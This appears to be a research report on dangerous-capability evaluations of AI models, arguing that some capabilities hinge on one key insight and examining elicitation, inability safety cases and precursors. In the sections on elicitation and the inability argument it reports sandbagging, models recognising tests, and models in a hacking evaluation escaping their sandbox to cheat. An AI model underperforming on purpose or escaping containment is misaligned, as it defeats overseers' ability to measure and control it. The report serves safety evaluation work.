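# Dangerous AI capabilities that depend on one key insight, and testing by supplying it

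## How dangerous capabilities are tested, and what a failed test leaves open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release to help them decide what safeguards a model needs or whether to release it at all. They have to test because a model's abilities emerge in training and are not programmed by hand. Developers do not know what a model can do until they try it, and sometimes not even then, as Barnett and Thiergart observe in *Declare and Justify* (2024). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

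*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill doesn't always meet that standard. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges, so the explanation helps a curious student very little, but it could help a state that already has an enrichment plant a good deal.

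Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power company, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that raises a person with no hacking background to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string of text. Evaluators must judge how well a proxy represents the real task. For chemical and biological tests, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether the results under- or overestimate the risk, partly because the tests cover single tools, while real projects combine several.

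In a hacking test, the model usually works as an agent. A program gives it a goal and a set of tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write the next command, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes such a test of o1, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred challenges, with twelve attempts at each, up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and a Linux system with security tools installed. The model solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. The test was unaided, meaning that the model got the goal and the tools but no help with the solution.

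### Getting the best out of a model

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools or training that evaluators use to bring out its best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

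The pattern is common beyond that one benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tried an early version of o1 on long practical tasks and estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites another METR result in which changing the elicitation affected performance on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version did.

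In 2024, OpenAI described its o1 results as a lower bound on the risk, since more prompting, fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task), longer runs or different scaffolding might bring out more capability. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI instead says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort removes one cause of underestimation but not the others OpenAI listed in 2024, so "upper bound" can only mean the best result under the conditions tested.

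Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, is a different problem because it can happen even when the evaluators do everything right. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from one that holds back on safety work such as security review. Only the first kind would falsify the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the best recent evidence is about the second. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when a coding task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also quotes Marcus Williams as saying there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Anthropic, the maker of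 the Claude models, still regards sandbagging of capability tests as a real possibility. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company warns that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and that a model could lower its score either on its own or because a human told it to.

The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on worked examples of the task, on the theory that this makes a hidden ability hard to suppress. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software flaws. But there are no worked examples for a kind of flaw that no human has discovered. So if a capability depends on an idea no human has had, evaluators can't use one of their strongest tools, whether the model is hiding the idea or hasn't thought of it.

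### The inability argument

When a model does badly in a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer can argue that the model is safe because the failure shows it cannot cause the harm in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument, in which a system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. It is one kind of safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write safety cases.

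The short version hides a good many steps. In the template that Goemans and colleagues drew up for hacking, the evidence at the bottom is a score below some threshold. To get from there to safety, a developer must also show that:

- the evaluators made no material errors and elicited the model's abilities as fully as the threat requires;
- failure on the proxy tasks implies failure at the real attack;
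- the threats under test include the easiest ways of doing serious harm, so that a model which cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything worse.

The last of these is less reliable than it looks, because how hard an attack is depends on which ideas people already have. A route that experts rank as very hard may be hard only because nobody has found the trick that makes it simple.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and their chain of tests covers only the conventional ones, so even this careful version of the inability argument does not cover new ideas. They accept that evaluators may be unable to foresee what to test for when an attack is unlike any seen before. The template therefore relies on watching for novel attacks after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and having a procedure for taking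 the model offline quickly. They note that this could fail because harm may arrive faster than anyone can respond, or because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that no language model release had yet led to a novel cyberattack. The worry is less speculative now. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had used a previously unknown vulnerability, got out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Using an unknown flaw is not necessarily a new kind of attack, but the models were trying to cheat on the test and found a route that its designers had not closed.

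AI companies still routinely make inability claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* places its models below the company's highest cybersecurity level, Critical, because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) similarly reports no indication that Claude Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and rates it as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with new ones. Each claim covers only one model. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached Critical, and according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, it discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing.

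An inability argument can also fail because the harm doesn't require the ability being tested. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, since that would take both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and the model fell short in tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the counterexample of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012, without any stealth being involved, when a faulty software deployment sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. The example shows that Gemini's low stealth scores were weaker evidence of safety than DeepMind's argument needed, though it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

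### Two premises and the doubts about them

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify two assumptions behind safety cases of this kind. The first is that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors to a dangerous capability, which are measurable, appear before it and help predict it.

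They object to the premise about absence because a success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves much less. After a failure, there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it without further training. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may look safe but still be able to learn what it lacks during the task.

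They make an exception for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, and they can have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, provided that nobody steals the model. There is no such comparison for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

Suppose a model fails twelve independent attempts at a task. If its chance of success on each attempt were above about 22%, it would fail all twelve less than 5% of the time, so the result is decent evidence against frequent success. But a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average will fail all twelve about 89% of the time, and will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that zero successes don't set a firm upper limit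 on what a model can do. A short run of attempts can easily miss a hard idea that the model produces only occasionally.

The premise about precursors concerns future models. Developers plan to watch for milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, and to stop or add protections when they see them. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart grant that some abilities emerge in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But they do not think anyone can rigorously justify the premise in general. The supposed precursor may not be necessary, the gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the interval between tests, or both may arrive together because a third factor produces them.

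These failures are possible, but the two papers document no case of a dangerous capability that arrived without warning. The premise is unproven, though it may still be true. Developers seem to share some of the doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that keep current models below the threshold for novel biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would give advance warning of this.

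### Two readings of a zero

Even with good elicitation and no sandbagging, a model may score zero because it lacked the skill to carry out a plan or because it never had the idea that the plan needed. OpenAI saw both problems in o1's hacking attempts. It wrote that the model "often had good insights" but sometimes executed them poorly. It also wrote that its models sometimes failed to change course when a first strategy did not work, or missed a key insight needed to solve the task. OpenAI did not report how many failures were of each kind, and the percentages do not distinguish between them.

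An attempt at a task that depends on one key idea succeeds only if the model finds the idea and then carries it out. Suppose one model finds the idea nine times in ten but can execute it only once in a thousand tries, while another finds it once in a thousand tries but then executes it nine times in ten. Both succeed in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, so in a test of twelve attempts both will almost certainly score zero. The first model needs much more skill before it is dangerous, but the second may need only a sentence stating the idea, which could come from a user, a published paper or a lucky attempt of its own.

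A few tests hint at where a model is weak. OpenAI's o1 models did well on written questions about the four later, practical stages of creating a biological threat, but badly on questions about the first stage, ideation. This result is only suggestive, because answering questions is very different from laboratory work and ideation is broader than a single missing idea. In a newer OpenAI test, EUREKA-Bench, models must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and the novelty of a method is graded separately from its accuracy. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for the test, which is that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threatening lines of research "that are hard to anticipate".

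For most failed tests, nobody has determined whether the model lacked skill or an insight, meaning a short idea that is hard to find and makes the rest workable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 could produce pieces of exploits but no complete attack. That suggests a lack of skill, but joining the pieces may also have required an idea. When the missing part is an insight, both of Barnett and Thiergart's doubts become more specific. The first is whether insights have precursors that would let evaluators see one coming. The second is whether evaluators can bound the remaining risk if they give the model the insight at the start and it still fails.

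## What it means for a capability to depend on one insight

To tell a missing insight from missing skill, one first needs a definition. A capability is insight-gated when a model lacks it mainly because it does not find the insight, and not because it cannot do the rest. For a single attempt,

P(success) = P(finds insight) × P(success given insight) + P(does not find it) × P(success without it)

The first factor is the discovery rate, which is how often the model finds the insight unaided. The second measures execution, which is all the work that remains once the model knows the insight. The last term covers other routes to the goal, including luck.

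A model might find the insight once in 10,000 attempts, complete the rest of the task 60% of the time when it has the insight, and never succeed without it. Unaided, it would succeed in 0.006% of attempts, so evaluators would have to run it about 50,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If they told it the insight, the same model would succeed 60% of the time.

Telling a model the insight raises its chance of success by (1 − discovery rate) × (success with the insight − success without it), where the discovery rate is how often the model finds the insight on its own. The gain is large only if the model rarely finds the insight and does much better with it. A model that finds the insight nine times in ten gains little, as does one that usually succeeds another way.

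The identity follows from ordinary probability and holds for any idea. Evaluators who use it to interpret a test also assume that a model given the insight is equivalent to one that found it. But either could have an advantage. A model that found the idea has already worked through much of the problem and may understand it better, while a model that was given the idea has more of its time and budget left.

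### Accumulated skill

A model can also score near zero on a long task even when it has every idea the task requires. If a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all twenty about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them about 82% of the time. No single sentence of advice produces that gain, because the errors are spread across all twenty steps.

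An insight can be seen as one step in a chain that a model is far less likely to get right than the others. Two models might each succeed at a twenty-step task about once in 10,000 attempts. If the first gets each step right 63% of the time, telling it exactly how to do one of them raises its success rate only to about once in 6,500 attempts. If the second gets each of nineteen steps right 99% of the time but the remaining step only once in 8,000 tries, telling it how to do that step raises its success rate to 83%.

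Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that required no insight from the model. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, as did models that reason before they answer. The best of those reasoning models at the time, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

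The calculation for twenty steps assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the attempt. Real agents don't fully meet these assumptions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step on long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, but concluded in 2026 that it probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing success across different tasks cannot settle this, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Direct measurements of steps are better evidence, and they suggest that errors become more frequent later on. The figures of 12% and 82% are therefore only illustrations, but small gains in reliability do compound over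 a long task.

### Why a sudden jump does not prove an insight gate

Gradual progress can produce a sudden capability. People worried about AI risk often answer the reassurance that AI has so far improved smoothly with this point. Even if a system gets only slightly better every day, it may go quickly from sometimes outwitting its opponents to reliably outwitting them. Chess engines improved fairly steadily for decades, yet grandmasters went from winning most of their games against engines to losing most of them in about ten years.

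The argument is right that what matters is whether the system can do the dangerous thing. But it describes a change that people could have predicted by tracking the underlying skill, as they could with chess ratings. A capability that depends on one insight can go from 0.006% to 60% success in an afternoon while every measure of the model's skill stays the same. A jump in scores between two models could come from either improved skill or the insight.

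A sudden jump in ability may also come from the way researchers score it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent from smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. The paper's explanation uses the arithmetic of the twenty steps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L digits right with a probability of roughly p to the power L. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while the score for perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

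"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family of models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The ability appeared suddenly as the models got larger when only perfect answers counted, but the same answers showed steady improvement when scored by how many corrections each one needed. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on perfect answers. In a large collection of other tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

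Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that none of this rules out real emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replies that their smoother metrics do not properly measure whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and that some jumps still appear under continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

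A jump in a dangerous capability can be a real jump in danger even if it depends on the metric. An attack with one wrong step may achieve nothing, so a score that gives no partial credit often matches the harm best. Schaeffer and colleagues offer evaluators a way to get earlier warning by also measuring how close the model came. This should work well when a model lacks reliability over many steps. It is less clear what a near miss would look like when the model lacks one idea.

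### Three marks of an insight

A missing insight is short to state and hard to find but easy to check, and supplying it to the model greatly changes the result.

The supplied insight should be short because almost any solver does better with a complete worked solution. A worked solution includes most of the execution as well as the insight, so a gain from it doesn't show what the solver lacked. If the insight is given in a sentence or a short paragraph, the model still has to do the rest of the work.

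"Hard to find" means a low discovery rate. How much protection a low rate gives depends on how easy it is to check results. With the numbers above, 100,000 unaided attempts would almost certainly include a success. If a program can check each attempt in a second, a patient user can keep going until one works, but if each check takes a month in a laboratory, the user has no practical way to pick out the success from the failures. Only the finished result has to be easy to check. A half-formed idea may look hopeless even to an expert until somebody works it out.

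The effect of telling the model the idea is the most direct evidence of the three, since it is measured by comparing the same model on the same task with and without the idea. The effect can be negative even when the idea is true and relevant.

A missing fact is the thing most easily confused with a missing insight. A password, for example, is short, decisive, and hard to guess but easy to check, so it has all three marks of an insight. But the solver has to see the password somewhere or be told it, whereas it could in principle reach an insight by reasoning from what it already has. Evaluators can therefore give a model the facts that a real attacker could look up, but they cannot list the ideas that nobody has had. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because an insight may consist of seeing what an obscure fact, such as a quirk described in a processor manual, makes possible.

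Missing resources are easier to recognise, because an explanation cannot replace them. Even a perfect explanation of uranium enrichment does not supply the equipment. Computing power is a partial exception, since more of it lets a model make more attempts, which gives it more chances to find the idea.

Tacit skill is know-how that experts have but cannot fully put into words, such as a laboratory technique that works for one technician and keeps failing for another. It therefore doesn't meet the requirement that an insight be short. Sinha and colleagues distinguish knowledge, some of which may be tacit, from planning and from execution, by which they mean carrying out the plan. An insight usually changes the plan. This report uses "execution" more broadly to mean everything after the insight, including any remaining planning.

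### The Jacobian conjecture

The best recent test of this definition comes from mathematics. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant shows, at each point, whether another map can reverse the map near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

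In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its determinant is −2 at every point, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. (The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.)

The counterexample is very easy to check, but finding it was much harder. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published a computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), dated July 20, within a day of the announcement. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a map of this size must satisfy over a thousand equations at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

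But checking the result doesn't reveal the idea behind it. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that current AI models tend to give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Other mathematicians then worked out the "why" in at least three different ways.

David Speyer proposed one explanation, which Gao (2026) developed in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. It can be stated in one line: sweep the tangent lines of a plane curve. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. So a map that takes a tangent line and a position along it, and returns the point at that position, will reach many points more than once and therefore has no inverse. The map's Jacobian determinant is not constant, because it falls to zero on the curve, but a third variable and a careful change of coordinates cancel the unwanted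 factor. The remaining step is to choose a curve that satisfies a finite list of algebraic conditions.

Tao starts from multiplication instead. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors, so three different pairs give the same product. These pairs are the three points that map to the same place. Tao then splits the problem into three properties that can be pursued separately. One of them still depends on a coincidence for which Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

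The third route is the most elementary. No component of a reversible map can be a product of simpler polynomials, so van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, builds a map around a component that does factor. He makes the simplest choice available at each step and solves the equations that follow, which gives Alpöge's map in different coordinates.

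If three ideas all lead to the same counterexample, none of them is the single key insight, and a model's discovery rate has to count every idea that would have been enough. An evaluator who considers only tangent lines could underestimate a model that is likely to try factoring.

### When one insight turns out to be several

Van den Essen's version raises a harder problem for the definition, which is that there may never have been one big insight. Apart from the starting point, his argument is a series of modest choices and school-level algebra, with no step that looks brilliant.

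The simplicity is partly due to hindsight. Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he took his starting point from Alpöge's example after a former student remarked on one of its components. He writes that he had at first assumed that extending the simpler, two-variable expression behind it was "too much to hope for". Knowing that an answer exists, and roughly what it looks like, is a large hint. Before July 2026, a mathematician who made the same choices had no assurance that they would work.

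Still, a discovery can need several small ideas at once. If a solver needs four, and independently finds each of them one time in ten, it finds all four once in 10,000 attempts. The earlier example has the same discovery rate, so an unaided test can't distinguish the two cases. But here, telling the solver one of the ideas raises the rate only to 1 in 1,000, and telling it three raises the rate to 1 in 10.

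There is a little direct evidence that the Jacobian counterexample was of this kind. A forum user, SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, showed the answer to one copy of Claude Fable and had it write hints for a fresh copy, then removed hints when the task was too easy and added some when it was too hard. SonOfLilit ended up with four ideas, which were to:

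- ignore the standard simplifications of the problem
- work in three dimensions and not two
- look for a map that sends three points to one and not two to one
- combine two functions whose determinants cancel almost everywhere.

This is weak evidence because SonOfLilit is not a mathematician, relied on hints from a copy that knew the answer, and warns that the short list is probably too condensed for Fable to use consistently. But the experiment is close to the right one, and it produced a short list rather than a single sentence.

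Puzzles show a similar pattern. When *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) removed the hints that came with human-written puzzles, two recent models lost 23.5 and 26.3 percentage points on puzzles with two or more hints, but at most 4.8 points on puzzles with one hint. Only forty puzzles had hints, and people may write more hints for harder puzzles.

The problem had stood for 87 years before Alpöge's announcement. According to Gao, a mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples one day later, and by the end of July Gao had a general method for building them in higher dimensions. But these mathematicians had received a finished example, not just an idea, so their speed shows how much the answer helped, but not how much the insight alone would have. Outsiders also don't know Fable's discovery rate. Van den Essen wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, beyond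 the use of AI.

### Return-oriented programming

An example from computer security is closer to the dangers that evaluators worry about. Early attacks on software often inserted the attacker's own code into a running program, so defenders stopped computers from running inserted code. Attackers could still misuse whole functions already present, and one natural response was to remove the dangerous ones.

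*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that an attack need not insert code or call any function. An ordinary program already contains many short fragments of instructions that can perform any computation when combined in the right way. The technique became known as return-oriented programming, and defences against it have existed for years.

The idea is short to state and easy to check, because an attack built on it either works or doesn't. Whether it was one insight is less clear. Shacham (2008), in *Return-Oriented Programming*, lists earlier steps: attacks without inserted code in 1997, the use of unintended instructions in 1999, and the chaining of several existing functions in 2001. *The Dynamics of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, a retrospective ten years later, calls the 2007 paper "the first systematic formulation of code reuse". On that reading, Shacham's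 contribution was to see that known tricks were instances of something fully general. That is still an insight, but a much smaller one for someone who knew the three tricks than for someone who knew none. Others who had the same pieces might have reached it independently.

The effect of supplying the insight varies just as much. An experienced security researcher could do a great deal after hearing the idea in one sentence, so their capability was insight-gated. A beginner's was not, because after hearing the same sentence they would still have to find the fragments and make them work together, and would probably fail.

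### Degrees, and who is solving

No natural threshold separates insight-gated capabilities from the rest. Suppose a solver succeeds 60% of the time with the insight and never without it. If the solver finds the insight unaided in 1 of 10,000 attempts, the insight is clearly a gate. If the solver finds it in one of three, it clearly isn't much of a gate, since supplying it only raises success from 20% to 60%. A rate of 1 in 50 could go either way. The number of attempts the solver can make also matters. A gate that would stop a person with one try may not stop an organisation that can run a model 100,000 times and check the results automatically.

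The amount of help can also vary continuously. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models part of a worked solution to each problem and varied how much they showed. Average accuracy rose smoothly with the amount shown, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. Without help, one family of models scored close to zero on school mathematics problems until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With a random half of the solution's words visible, models trained with roughly a thousandth as many operations scored above 7%.

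These curves are averages, however. If a model's chance of solving each problem jumps when one decisive sentence appears, the average over many problems will still rise smoothly as long as that sentence comes at a different place in each solution. So the results don't rule out sudden jumps on single problems. But when van Adrichem and colleagues revealed solutions from the beginning, accuracy hardly moved until most of the text was visible, which suggests that many of the solutions had no decisive idea near the start.

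Hints can help one model and harm another. *MathAdv* (2026) gave several models plain-language hints while they wrote formal, computer-checkable proofs. Two general-purpose DeepSeek models improved, but two models with specialised training in formal proofs did substantially worse, perhaps because the hints interfered with the patterns they had learned. A capability therefore depends on one insight only for a given model, set of tools and number of attempts. The model's successor may find the idea routinely or no longer need it.

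## Whether human insights give advance signs

To get warning of an insight, evaluators need some sign that comes before it. Research on people is the natural place to look first, because psychologists and sociologists have studied human discovery for much longer than anyone has studied AI models. Such a sign could come from the person solving the problem, who might feel the answer getting closer, or from their field, where related results might build up until somebody takes the last step.

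### What solvers feel before the answer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people feel an insight coming. While people worked on a problem, an experimenter clicked every 15 seconds to prompt them to mark how close they felt to the answer on a three-centimetre line from "cold" to "hot". The marks should move gradually towards "hot" if people sense their progress, but stay near "cold" until the answer arrives if it comes without warning.

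In one of the insight puzzles, a prisoner's rope is only half as long as he needs to reach the ground, but he divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. The answer is that he splits the rope lengthwise. The first experiment compared such puzzles with problems that take several ordinary steps, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with four containers of other sizes. In the second experiment, students had four minutes for each of five insight puzzles and five algebra problems from a school textbook.

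In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth ratings climbed gradually on the algebra problems and rose very little on the insight puzzles. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the difference with gamma, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and got 0.35 from the 39 students with usable ratings. Roughly, when the same student solved an algebra problem and an insight puzzle, warmth rose more steeply on the algebra problem about two times in three and on the insight puzzle the other third of the time, ignoring ties. The first experiment, with 19 people, found a smaller difference in the same direction, with a gamma of 0.26.

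Students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, 48 of them ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. The rankings matched the results moderately well for algebra, with a rank correlation (gamma) of 0.40, but for insight puzzles the gamma was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%.

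Other people's results predicted a student's success on the insight puzzles much better than the student's own predictions did. When Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the puzzles by how many students solved them, the ranking predicted an individual's successes with a gamma of 0.77.

Metcalfe and Wiebe then proposed defining insight by the sudden jump in warmth. That definition makes it trivially true that insights come without a feeling of progress. But an idea can be short, hard to find and easy to check without arriving suddenly, and whether a feeling of progress precedes ideas of that kind is still an open question.

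Later experiments have had mixed results. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that feelings of warmth rose more abruptly when people solved a riddle with an "Aha!" experience than without one, and *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* lists other studies with similar results. But in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, which Metcalfe co-authored, 51 people watched short videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. Solutions that people attributed to insight were more accurate and held with more confidence than other solutions, but the warmth ratings before them were no different.

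Warmth can also mislead. In an earlier study of Metcalfe's, warmth rose by at most one point on a ten-point scale before 78% of the correct answers, while it tended to rise more gradually before wrong ones, so someone who felt steadily closer to the answer was more likely to get it wrong. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) cites later work in which sudden solutions were correct more often than step-by-step ones.

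### Progress that solvers cannot report

People may make progress toward an insight without feeling it. In one of the two theories that Kizilirmak and colleagues describe, people get closer to the solution gradually but notice only when their closeness crosses a threshold. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite several experiments as evidence that people cannot put some of the work behind an insight into words. In one of them, from 1990, Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words. A fourth word connected the words in one set, but nothing connected the words in the other. People who could not find the connecting word still picked the connected set more often than chance. In another task, Bowers revealed clues one at a time and asked for a guess after each. The guesses got closer to the answer before people had any hunch that their guesses were promising.

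This is the best human evidence that insights have precursors, but its use as a warning is limited. Bowers could tell that the guesses were getting closer because he already knew the answer. An evaluator worried about an attack method that nobody has thought of has no answer to compare the guesses with. Comparing guesses in this way might show how close a solver is to a known idea, but it is much less useful for an unknown one.

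### Ideas that several people find at once

If insights depend on what a field already knows, several people should sometimes reach the same one independently, and they do. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. According to a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

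The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many results that other scientists later rediscovered.

This hypothesis is hard to test, because when a discovery has only one known author, somebody else might otherwise have made it a little later. Merton himself qualified the claim of inevitability two years later, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that it holds only under conditions that researchers have barely identified. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

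A list of multiple discoveries also gives no rate, as Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out. To get one, somebody has to count the ideas that only one person had. Clancy reviews several attempts:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% per project.
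- In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins.
- Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2% to 3% a year, an idea that its discoverer drops is more likely than not to remain unpublished 20 years later. The calculation uses the same constant chance for every idea. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and a powerful new kind of attack could well be one.

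Many ideas can be missed even when the list of multiples is long. Suppose that chance alone decides who finds what, and that each idea within reach gets one discoverer on average. Then about 37% of the ideas get exactly one discoverer, 26% get two or more, and 37% get none. About two in five known discoveries would be multiples, and a historian might call discovery nearly inevitable even though more than a third of the ideas had been missed. If only 3% of discoveries were multiples, the same arithmetic would leave about 94% of the ideas unfound. That figure is surely too high, because people stop looking for an idea once someone publishes it, which keeps the number of multiples down.

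The Cold War provides more direct evidence of ideas that stayed unfound. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other for decades. Clancy cites Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact became easier, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

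### Two cases from computer security

Spectre and Meltdown are the standard example of a security field that was ready for an idea. To save time, modern processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the result, but the discarded work changes how quickly the processor later responds, and an attacker can measure those changes to learn secret data. Processors had worked this way since the 1990s. In 2017, Jann Horn at Google, a group at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus Technology each found Meltdown. Horn also found Spectre that year, as did Paul Kocher and his collaborators. The flaws became public in January 2018.

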